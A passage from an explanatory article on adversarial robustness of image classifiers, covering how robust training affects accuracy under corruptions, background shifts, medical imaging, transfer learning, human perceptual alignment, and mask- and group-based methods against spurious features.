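| 50 million generated images, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | +8.0 | +13.6 |
| More computation, CIFAR-10 | Network with 50 million generated images | +0.4 | +3.0 |
| Robust Alignment, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| MMA, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | +4.0 | −6.6 |
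| Multi-level network set to 8/255, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | +3.4 | −6.0 |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-100 | Best single robust network | +7.9 | −0.9 |

Extra data clearly improves the frontier between clean and robust accuracy, which supports the view that a shortage of data causes much of the accuracy loss. More computation and Robust Alignment improve it a little. MMA and the multi-level network mostly land at another point on the same frontier, or below it. MixedNUTS loses some robustness, but far less than TRADES did on CIFAR-10 when β went from 3 to 1, which lowered robust accuracy by 5 points and raised clean accuracy by about 3.

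The best remedy therefore depends on why a developer wants robustness. A developer who only needs high accuracy with and without attacks can mix a robust network with a standard one and keep the non-robust features. Reducing reliance on those features requires using the robust network alone. On CIFAR-100, the robust network currently has 75.2% clean accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the mixture, although part of the difference comes from the extra data used to train the mixture's standard network.

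## Do robust features hold up better when the data change?

The clean and robust accuracies so far were measured on test images of the same kind as the training images. In use, a classifier must also handle blurred photographs, scans from other hospitals and objects in unfamiliar places. Researchers call this difference between training data and data in use a distribution shift. Features that survive the worst perturbation within a budget may not survive a shift, because their robustness covers only small pixel changes to images from the original distribution. A shift can go beyond such changes in two ways.

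First, a change in the data can alter the pixels by much more than the budget. Cutting the contrast of the invented dog photograph to a quarter moves its brightest pixel by 30/255, almost four times the usual budget of 8/255. The shape feature falls from +1.20 to +0.30 and the texture feature from +0.80 to +0.20, so the shape, which is the robust feature, loses more. Blur can do the opposite, since averaging the first two pixels with each other, and the last two with each other, leaves the shape at +1.20 and erases the texture.

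Second, a shift can change which features predict which label. If most dogs in the training photographs are on grass and most in the new ones are on carpets, grass no longer predicts "dog". Adversarial training doesn't protect against this, because backgrounds are usually robust features.

Fragile features can also survive a shift, since the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

### Noise, blur and fog

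The standard tests for changes in image quality are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 artificial corruptions to ordinary test images at five levels of severity, including noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Early results for robust networks conflicted. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that l-infinity adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, although earlier work had found an improvement on CIFAR-10-C.

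*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) attributes part of the conflict to the perturbation budget. A ResNet-18 scored about 75% on CIFAR-10-C after standard training, 82.7% after adversarial training with a budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. A larger budget lowers accuracy on clean images, and the loss carries over to corrupted ones. Earlier studies had mostly used published robust networks without adjusting the budget.

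The table shows results with the best budget for each norm. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | – | – |

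Adversarial training brings a large gain on CIFAR-10-C but less than one point on the bigger photographs. Adding random noise to half the training images did slightly better on CIFAR-10-C and takes less computation. But that comparison favours noise, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions.

These averages hide losses on particular corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* cites an adversarially trained network that was 55.29% accurate on the most severe contrast corruption, compared with 85.66% for a standard network. Fog had a similar effect. According to the paper, noise and many kinds of blur mainly affect fine detail, which adversarial training teaches a network to ignore, while fog and low contrast affect the broad light and dark areas that the network then depends on more. When the researchers added noise only at the lowest frequencies,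 the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

Frequency doesn't explain everything, though. The researchers also trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, which should have prepared it for fog. But its accuracy on the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a standard network.

### Medical images

Corruptions can matter more in medicine, where image quality varies between machines. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, covering tissue slides, retinal scans, chest X-rays, CT slices and breast ultrasound.

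For each dataset, the researchers trained three networks with the same architecture. They trained the first in the standard way, the second using TRADES with β = 5 and an l-infinity budget of 4/255, and the third on images perturbed towards randomly chosen labels, so that the features useful for learning were mainly non-robust. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, because some classes are much more common than others.

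The network trained on non-robust features scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, the tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, the chest X-rays, it scored 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Random labels allow the leakage that Goh described, so weak traces of robust features may account for some of this accuracy. Still, the scores are high enough that medical images very likely contain useful non-robust features.

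The researchers then tested the networks on MedMNIST-C, which adds noise, blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and other corruptions to the test images. The table gives the results for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, the retinal scans.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0.0% |
| PathMNIST | TRADES | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
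| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0.0% |
| OctMNIST | TRADES | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 10 to 12 percentage points and raised it on corrupted ones by 21 to 33. The retinal scans in OctMNIST fall into four classes, so the standard network did little better than guessing on the corrupted scans. If a clinic had both ordinary and corrupted images, the robust network would be more accurate overall once about 37% of the tissue slides, or 24% of the retinal scans, were corrupted.

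PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. The robust network did not perform best on corrupted X-rays, and the network trained only on non-robust features still did well on them. Ordinary corruptions apparently leave many of those features intact, even though an adversary can reverse them with a perturbation of 4/255.

The images were only 32 pixels wide, the corruptions were artificial, and all the networks were of one convolutional type. The most important limitation is that the researchers didn't train any network on corrupted images. They acknowledge that doing so might shrink the gap. The CIFAR-10-C results suggest it could shrink a lot, since training with simple noise worked as well there as adversarial training.

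*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares its combination of robust training and data augmentation with six other methods, including adversarial training alone and augmentation alone, on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound. The combination did best both under attack and under distribution shift, while keeping high clean accuracy. Robust features therefore seem worth having alongside augmentation, but they don't replace it.

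### Backgrounds and other spurious features

Corruptions damage the image but leave the object in its usual surroundings. When the surroundings change, robust training can make a network worse. Moayeri and colleagues explain why with a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of features. Core features determine the answer. Spurious features only correlate with the core ones, so without an attacker the best weights ignore them. With an attacker, the average loss becomes

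c₂·σ² + (c₁·σ + ε·‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the mean squared error on clean inputs, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. The term ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights. For an l2 attack it is their l2 length, and for an l-infinity attack it is the sum of their absolute values. Training under attack therefore favours small weights, and a spurious feature can help to keep them small.

Suppose the answer equals one core feature, and a spurious feature is an exact copy of it in the training data. Weights of (1, 0) and (½, ½) on the two features then predict equally well. An l2 attack of size 0.5 can move the first prediction by 0.5 but the second by only 0.35, because the attacker has to split the change between two features. Adversarial training therefore gives the spurious feature half the weight. If the new data reverse the spurious feature, the two features cancel and the prediction is always zero.

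An l-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so splitting the weight equally between features gains nothing. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, weights of (0, ⅓) also predict perfectly, and an attack of 0.5 moves the prediction by only 0.17. Adversarial training then produces a model that relies on the spurious feature alone. An image's background can be such a feature, since it often fills much of the picture and differs greatly between classes.

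Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half with l2 budgets and half with l-infinity budgets. On ImageNet-C, where objects keep their usual backgrounds, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to clean accuracy. It fell further on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. Two other tests give clearer evidence because they change only the background, while ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint.

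In ImageNet-9, each picture's background comes from another picture of either the same class or a random class. Random-class backgrounds reduced accuracy more for nine of the ten l2 networks and five of the ten l-infinity networks than for standard networks. A ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50. Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds, and 95% of the training pictures have matching backgrounds. Mismatched backgrounds hurt all the l2 networks and 60% of the l-infinity networks more than they hurt standard networks.

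The l2 results agree well with the theory. The l-infinity results are mixed, and the theory doesn't explain why some of those networks relied on backgrounds less than standard networks did. The theory also assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is reasonable when the spurious feature is a background but not when it is the object's colour.

A further experiment shows why robust training can lead networks to rely on spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to class, by about eight times the usual attack budget of 8/255. Standard networks were more accurate under attack when the tint predicted the class more reliably, as long as the test images kept the tint. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images.

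*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyzes a model in which l-infinity training can reduce reliance on a spurious feature. This can happen when the spurious feature is only moderately correlated with the label, or when the correlation is strong but the core feature separates the classes more easily. If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature separates the classes more easily, training with either norm can increase the reliance. The paper tests this only on synthetic data with two features and very small perturbations, so it is unclear whether it explains the mixed results on photographs.

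### Photographs from new sources

Few changes outside the laboratory are purely a corruption or purely a change of background. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on unmodified images from other sources. They use two measures. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy that the trend among standard models predicts from its ordinary accuracy. Relative robustness is how much robust training changes a model's accuracy on the new images. A model can have effective robustness without relative robustness if it loses little accuracy on the new images but had low accuracy to begin with.

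Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two sets of video frames, where the test takes a model's worst answer among nearby frames that look almost the same. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate than standard ones, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average. Small changes between frames resemble the small perturbations used in adversarial training, so the training helps, but not enough to make up for the lower starting accuracy.

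On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, resistance to attacks was almost unrelated to effective robustness, with a correlation of −0.05. Adversarial training did best on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. One adversarially trained model with a modified architecture had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its standard counterpart. Renditions usually preserve an object's shape but not its texture, which probably explains why robust features did well.

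Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only measure that helped across several of these shifts, but it didn't help every model. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which tested 55 ImageNet models, also found that pretraining on more data improved robustness to natural changes. Within one architecture, it found a trade-off between that robustness and robustness to attacks.

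Worst-case training can also use natural changes, such as different weather, as its perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains a generative model to imitate such a change, then trains the classifier on the worst versions the model produces. The paper reports test accuracy up to 20 to 30 points higher than that of classifiers trained against norm-bounded attacks. The method requires the developer to know roughly which change to expect and to have examples of it.

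### Reusing a robust network for a new task

Developers often adapt a network trained on ImageNet to a different task, which is called transfer learning. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared standard networks with l2-robust ones on 12 datasets. They either kept the network's features fixed and trained a new linear classifier on them, or fine-tuned the whole network. The table gives results for five of the datasets.

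| Dataset | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

Robust networks matched or beat standard ones on nearly every dataset, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. The advantage was much smaller after fine-tuning, when a standard network can also adapt its features.

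The largest gains were on the two CIFAR datasets, probably in large part because of image resolution. The researchers enlarged CIFAR's 32-pixel images to ImageNet size, which leaves them without real fine detail. When they shrank the other datasets' images to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the budget had almost the same effect as on CIFAR. With the original images, the best budgets on most other datasets were about ten times smaller than on CIFAR. A large budget seems to help when images lack fine detail and to hurt when the task depends on it.

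Moayeri and colleagues took their 20 networks from the collection that Salman and colleagues released, so the same kind of training can produce both features that are more useful for new tasks and a classifier that depends more on backgrounds. Both can be true because transfer learning fits a new classifier to labelled examples of the new task. A developer who keeps using the original classifier when the data change can't correct its weights this way.

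### Which changes favour robust features

The effect depends on whether a change disturbs fine detail, broad structure or the link between features and labels.

| Change | Effect of robust training | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur | Usually helps, if the budget is small enough | The change mainly disturbs fine detail |
| Fog, low contrast | Usually hurts | The change disturbs broad light and dark areas |
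| Paintings, sculptures | Can help | Shape survives better than texture |
| Unfamiliar backgrounds | Often hurts, especially with l2 training | Backgrounds are robust but no longer predict the label |
| New task with labelled examples | Often helps | A new classifier can reweight the features |

Images from a new hospital can differ in several of these ways at once. Its scanner may produce noisier or blurrier images, and robust features could help with those, as they did on most of the MedMNIST-C datasets. But Moayeri and colleagues also cite classifiers for pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on markers specific to one hospital. If such a marker is large and high-contrast, like a printed label in the corner of an X-ray, it is a robust feature, and adversarial training could make a network depend on it more. Artificially corrupted scans still contain the marker, so only tests on images from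 other hospitals would reveal the problem.

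## Are robust features the ones people use?

Robust features are not always the ones people use. A hospital's printed label on an X-ray can be a robust feature, but a radiologist looking for pneumonia would ignore it. Adversarial training might still bring a network closer to human vision than standard training does. Tsipras and colleagues point out that the perturbations used in adversarial training are usually small enough for people to overlook, so a network that learns to ignore them becomes more like a person in that respect.

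*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out a gap in the argument. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore some changes that people ignore, but it may not stop the network from ignoring changes that people notice. A robust network could still respond the same way to a photograph of a dog and an image that no person would recognise as a dog.

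### Gradients that people can read

The gradients that PGD follows also show which pixels most affect a network's error. Tsipras and colleagues displayed these gradients as images for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, only rescaling and clipping them. The images looked like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients.

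The four-pixel dog photograph shows how this can happen. The classifier that adds shape and texture multiplies the four brightnesses by 27, −23, 23 and −27. The signs alternate from pixel to pixel, so a picture of these weights would look like static. A classifier that uses only the shape multiplies the brightnesses by 2, 2, −2 and −2, and a picture of those weights has one bright half and one dark half, like the shape. The texture needs large weights because it varies so little between photographs, so it dominates the picture of the first classifier's weights even though it adds less to this photograph's score than the shape does (0.8 compared with 1.2).

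Tsipras and colleagues also attacked the networks with budgets far larger than those used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, they trained a network with an l2 budget of 1 and then allowed changes of up to 40. The resulting images often looked like examples of another class, while the same attack on a standard network produced images that looked like noisy versions of the originals. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and describe the gradient experiments as only exploratory.

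### Images made from a network's activations

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, changed one photograph until a network's activations just before the output were close to those for a second photograph. Ilyas and colleagues used a similar method to make their robustified training set. With a standard ResNet-50, the changed image still looked like the first photograph, but with a robust ResNet-50 it came to resemble the second. This also happened when the process started from random noise or when the second photograph showed a class that was absent from the training data.

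The paper's main numerical test limited how much the first photograph could be changed to match the second photograph's activations. A small change was enough for the standard network, but the robust network required one much larger than the training budget. Adversarial training penalises instability only within that budget, so it had also made the activations stable against much larger changes than those it penalised.

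Engstrom and colleagues also changed images to make a single activation as large as possible. In the robust network, maximising a given activation produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes, from different starting images. In the standard network, the patterns mostly looked meaningless.

These results are mainly example pictures, so they don't measure how well people recognise the images. Feather and colleagues measured this by asking people to assign images called model metamers to one of 16 categories. To make each metamer, they started with noise and changed it until the network's activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those for a natural image. As a result, the network gave both images the same label.

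People recognised metamers from the last layers of standard networks little more often than the 6% expected from guessing. Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. People still found the late-layer metamers of robust networks harder to recognise than natural images, so robust networks ignore some differences that matter to people.

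Greater robustness didn't clearly make metamers more recognisable, either. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, neither of them adversarially trained. One blurred its activations before shrinking them, which avoids a distortion called aliasing, and its metamers were much easier to recognise. Robustness alone therefore doesn't explain why adversarial training seems to make a network's metamers more recognisable.

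### Changing what people report seeing

If robust networks and people use some of the same features, an attack designed on a robust network should also affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* by showing people altered photographs of animals for a fifth of a second each and asking them to choose among nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab".

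The strongest results came from a ResNet-50 trained with an l2 budget of 3. When the attack could make changes of up to 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, while guessing would give 11%. Attacks designed on a standard network had almost no effect on people, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same budget. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

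A change of 30 is large for adversarial training. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it would move every pixel value by about 20/255. Gaziv and colleagues call it small because random noise of that size doesn't alter what people report, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change this large may well add parts of a cat to a picture of a dog, so a person who answers "cat" isn't clearly wrong.

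That makes the result more useful as evidence about features. The patterns that the robust network uses to identify a cat must also look like a cat to people, at least often enough to change their answers. The match is incomplete, since people needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did to show the same effect. It also depends on how the network was trained. Training with a budget of 1, or with l-infinity perturbations, gave weaker effects on people than training with a budget of 3.

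### Images on which robust networks disagree

A network can share many features with people and still draw the line between two classes in a different place. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, look for such differences by constructing images that two models classify differently. In its simplest form, the search maximises

min(probability that model A gives to class a, probability that model B gives to class b).

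The score is high only if both models are confident. One model might classify an image as a cat and the other as a horse, so any answer a person gives is evidence against at least one of them.

The researchers applied this to seven CIFAR-10 models and asked 60 people how likely each image was to contain each of the ten classes. Two adversarially trained networks predicted people's answers better than the standard networks did. A hybrid model, trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable an image is, did better still on the whole image set, which also included ordinary photographs. On the controversial images alone, it had no significant advantage over the adversarially trained networks. No model predicted a person's answers as well as the average of other people's answers did.

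Reznik and colleagues extended the test to four robust ImageNet networks. They made the pictures with an image generator to keep them from turning into unrecognisable noise, and used a search to adjust the generator's inputs until two of the networks gave different answers. This produced 1,008 images in eight classes, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". Sixty people took part, and each image went to ten of them, who chose between the two networks' answers.

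| Compared with individual participants' answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images designed to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four networks, on images designed to split two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, average over all images | 67.3% |
| Other individual participants | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other participants who saw the image | 85.0% to 86.8% |

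The design largely determines the result in the first row, so it doesn't show that the networks fail to match human vision. If one network answers "lion" and the other answers "garbage truck", and people have to choose one of the two, every human answer agrees with exactly one network. The two agreement rates must add up to 100%, so their average is 50% however human-like the networks are. Even two networks that matched people on 99% of ordinary photographs would average 50% on the images they disagree on.

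Reznik and colleagues reply that a single network could still have scored well. When they simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, that network agreed with the simulated answers 85% to 88% of the time. They are right, but a high score for one network would have meant lower scores for the others. In the real data, no network's share within a pair differed significantly from half. The first row therefore shows that none of the four networks is clearly closest to people, but it doesn't measure how far they are from people.

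The 17 other networks give better evidence, because the researchers didn't use them to make or select the images and nothing fixed their average at 50%. They agreed with individual participants 14 percentage points less often than participants agreed with one another. The best reached 73.2%, still well below the human figure.

This gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. An image that two robust networks classify differently is likely to be hard for other robust networks too, especially since some have similar architectures, whereas nobody selected images that people classify differently from one another. The experiment included no standard networks, so it can't show whether robust training narrowed or widened the gap. Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree with people significantly more often, but the sample was small and covered a limited range of robust accuracy.

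The result makes sense because adversarial training requires stable answers near the training images but doesn't directly constrain where the boundary between two classes lies farther away. People classify many of those more distant images consistently, and a network can satisfy the training objective while classifying them differently.

### Are people sensitive to non-robust features?

The comparison so far assumes that people don't respond to the faint patterns that mislead standard networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. They added a layer that imitates the human eye's blurring to each of ten networks, then designed perturbations of 32/255 to fool all ten at once. They showed each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed it with flashes of random black-and-white patterns,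 and asked people to choose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog".

People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on clean ones. To check whether the perturbations were just making the pictures harder to see, the researchers also added them upside down, which preserves their strength but breaks the match with the picture. People made fewer mistakes on these than on the adversarial images. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane. They chose the class that the attack had targeted more than half the time.

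With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled. But Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a weaker effect that persists when people look carefully. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. For example, an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" in one version and towards "truck" in the other. People had to say which looked more like a cat, or which more like a truck.

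With a perturbation of only 2/255, people chose as the attack predicted 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the attack did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was tiny but statistically reliable, since nearly 400 took part, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. People's choices between the same two images also depended on which question they were asked, so they weren't just picking the clearer image.

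Because these perturbations also worked on a separate network, they probably change predictive patterns in the data and don't only exploit bugs in one network. People therefore seem to have some access to non-robust features but give them very little weight. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants simply to classify single images, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. In this narrow respect, a network that ignored non-robust features would be slightly less like a person than one that gave them a little weight.

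Agreement between people and networks in forced-choice experiments should be interpreted cautiously. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate how networks would label adversarial images, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak, varied a lot between people and images, and fell to near chance when the choice of images and the available answers were controlled for. People may have picked the available label whose typical colour or outline best matched the image. The omelette experiment is less open to this objection because both versions come from the same photograph, but it still measures a preference between two odd options, not what people would say unprompted.

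### Explanations of a network's decisions

Adversarial training seems to bring networks closer to human vision than standard training does, but a robust network isn't necessarily human-like, and its RobustBench score doesn't measure how close it has come. Anyone who needs a network to classify as people do has to compare its answers with people's.

This also affects how to read explanations of a network's decisions. Many explanations are pictures of gradients, or images designed to raise an activation. For a standard network, researchers often have to add a rule that favours smooth or natural-looking images to make the pictures readable. Engstrom and colleagues point out that it is then hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the rule. Robust networks have the advantage of producing readable pictures without such a rule.

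A readable gradient map is still easy to over-interpret. If the map highlights a dog's head, small changes to those pixels would affect the network's score, but the network may not accept the same range of heads as a person would. A robust network's answers differed from people's on about a third of Reznik and colleagues' images, even though people mostly agreed with each other about what those images showed.

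Such an explanation is more convincing if it predicts how the network responds to changes in the image. If the map suggests that the network relies on the head and not the grass, a developer can cover the head, or replace the grass with carpet, and see whether the answer changes. This test matters especially for robust networks, because they can depend heavily on backgrounds, and a highlighted background looks like a natural part of the picture.

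## How can training exclude unwanted features that small perturbations do not reveal?

If replacing the grass in a picture changes a model's answer, the model relies on a feature that adversarial training probably won't remove. One comment in the 2019 *Distill* discussion focused on this limitation, arguing that non-robust features are a special case of a broader problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations that hold in the training data but can fail elsewhere. On this view, an adversarial attack is the worst case of a distribution shift, and researchers who study only small perturbations will overlook the other cases.

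Engstrom and colleagues agreed that perturbations bounded by a norm are a very small subset of the changes a model should withstand. But they replied that they had aimed to show that models use patterns people can't perceive, and that finding other such patterns would support their thesis. So the two sides disagree more about emphasis than about facts. Neither position gives developers a way to specify an unwanted feature that a norm doesn't capture.

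A hospital tag printed on an X-ray is one such feature. Suppose the letters on a tag are 200 brightness steps lighter than the film around them. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can darken the letters by 8 steps and lighten the film by 8, which still leaves a difference of 184. Adversarial training therefore does not discourage the network from using the tag, and may even make the network rely on it more, as happened with backgrounds. The developer has to supply other information about what the network should ignore.

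### Marking the irrelevant part of an image

The most direct information is a mask, which marks the pixels that shouldn't matter. In the basic method, which Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017, training minimises

L(x, y) + λ·‖mask × gradient of f at x‖² + ½β·‖θ‖².

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the network f for being sensitive to the marked pixels, since the mask is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The third keeps all the weights θ small.

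This penalty can miss a feature because a gradient describes only how the output changes very close to the training image. Suppose t is 0 for an X-ray without a tag and 1 for an X-ray with one, and the network's output includes the term tanh(10·(t − 0.5)). This term is almost exactly −1 without the tag and +1 with it, so the tag has a large effect on the answer. Yet the slope at both points is only about 0.002, so the penalty does little to discourage reliance on the tag, just as PGD can miss a weakness when gradients are masked.

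Keeping the weights very small would prevent such a steep curve, which is why gradient penalties need the third term. But small weights also make the network less sensitive to the lungs. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect on Decoy-MNIST, where half of each picture is a handwritten digit and the other half is a decoy whose colour reveals the label. The gradient penalty made the network insensitive to almost everything. The typical gradient in the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient in the digit half.

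Their alternative is adversarial training confined to the marked pixels:

L(x, y) + α · max over allowed δ of L(x + mask × δ, y).

The attack can't alter the rest of the image, so the allowed changes can be large enough to erase a tag without erasing a lung. Heo and colleagues searched for the worst change with PGD or, in small networks, calculated bounds on the output that hold for every allowed change.

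This method works less well when the marked region is large. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which D marked features each give the answer exactly, while one relevant feature gives it with noise of variance 1/K. If training adds random noise to the marked features, the model still places D/(D + K) of its total weight on them. With K = 10, this is 9% for one marked feature and 91% for a hundred. Searching for the worst perturbation should do better than adding random noise, but the search gets harder as the region grows. Heo and colleagues therefore combined the perturbations with the gradient penalty.

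The tests used Decoy-MNIST, photographs of plant leaves with the background marked, and skin photographs in which about half of the harmless lesions appear next to a coloured patch. The table shows each method's accuracy on the group of test images it classified least accurately, such as harmless lesions without a patch.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
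| Best earlier method using masks | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.9% |
| PGD on marked pixels | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| PGD on marked pixels and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Bounds for marked pixels and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Heo and colleagues report that their combined methods reduced errors by 20 to 90% compared with the previous best, with the largest reduction on the artificial dataset. For skin lesions, the worst-group error fell by only about 17%, and this measure doesn't reflect a drop in accuracy on cancers. Compared with standard training, PGD with the gradient penalty made the network rely less on the patch and raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. Because the new network misses more cancers, a clinic might reasonably prefer the original one, or at least a different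 threshold for calling a lesion cancerous.

### How good do the masks have to be?

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the steepest gradient they can find while changing the marked pixels. In the example with the tag, the search would reach t = 0.5, where the slope is 10 instead of 0.002. They report about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, including the combined method of Heo and colleagues.

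The gain depends on choosing the right version for each dataset. The version that samples random changes had the highest worst-group accuracy on skin lesions, 78.2% compared with 70.9% for the best earlier method, but scored only 66.5% on plant leaves. The version that calculates bounds reached 82.3% on plant leaves and 71.5% on skin lesions, where its results varied widely between runs. Ghitu and colleagues give no results for the bounds version on their two largest networks.

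Their findings about annotation are probably more useful. On a version of Decoy-MNIST with a small grey patch in one corner, the bounds version kept its accuracy when most of the masks were missing, as long as some remained. In general, masks for 20% of the training images can be enough. Errors in the masks matter more than missing ones. Masks that were too large did the most harm, because they also suppressed relevant pixels, while masks that were too small made little difference. Ghitu and colleagues advise developers to put the quality of masks before their number, and an annotator who is unsure where a tag ends should apparently mark too little rather than too much.

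Some of the methods' apparent tolerance for missing masks may come from the small-weights term. When Ghitu and colleagues first removed masks without changing that term, accuracy hardly changed for any method that used it. They suspect that general smoothing produced much of the benefit that earlier papers credited to the masks. This doubt applies less to the bounds version, which they trained without the term.

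Annotators can also mark the relevant part. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) trains networks so that their explanations fall inside boxes drawn around the object, and finds that a few coarse boxes can work about as well as guidance in words. This fits the result on mask size, since a loose box around a dog includes some of the grass but doesn't cut off the dog's legs.

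### Methods that use groups

A group label takes less work to produce than a mask because it records only whether an image contains the unwanted feature, not where. *NeuronTune* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a class and a spurious attribute, such as "pneumonia, no tag", and worst-group accuracy as accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

As an invented example, take 100 X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia. Of the 50 pneumonia cases, 45 have a tag, and of the 50 healthy cases, 5 have one. A classifier that looks only at the tag is right 90% of the time. One that looks only at the lungs is right, let us say, 80% of the time in every group. Standard training will favour the tag. If the loss instead gives each of the four groups equal weight, the tag is right only 50% of the time and the lungs still 80%, so training favours the lungs. Group distributionally robust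 optimisation (Group DRO) goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[L(x, y; θ) in group g].

For the skin lesions, Heo and colleagues found that Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 55.9% to 58.5% but lowered average accuracy from 77.3% to 66.6%. They call the comparison with their own method unfair to Group DRO, since masks contain more information than group labels. Group methods also need enough examples of the rare combinations, because reweighting could not separate pneumonia from the tag if every pneumonia case in the dataset had one.

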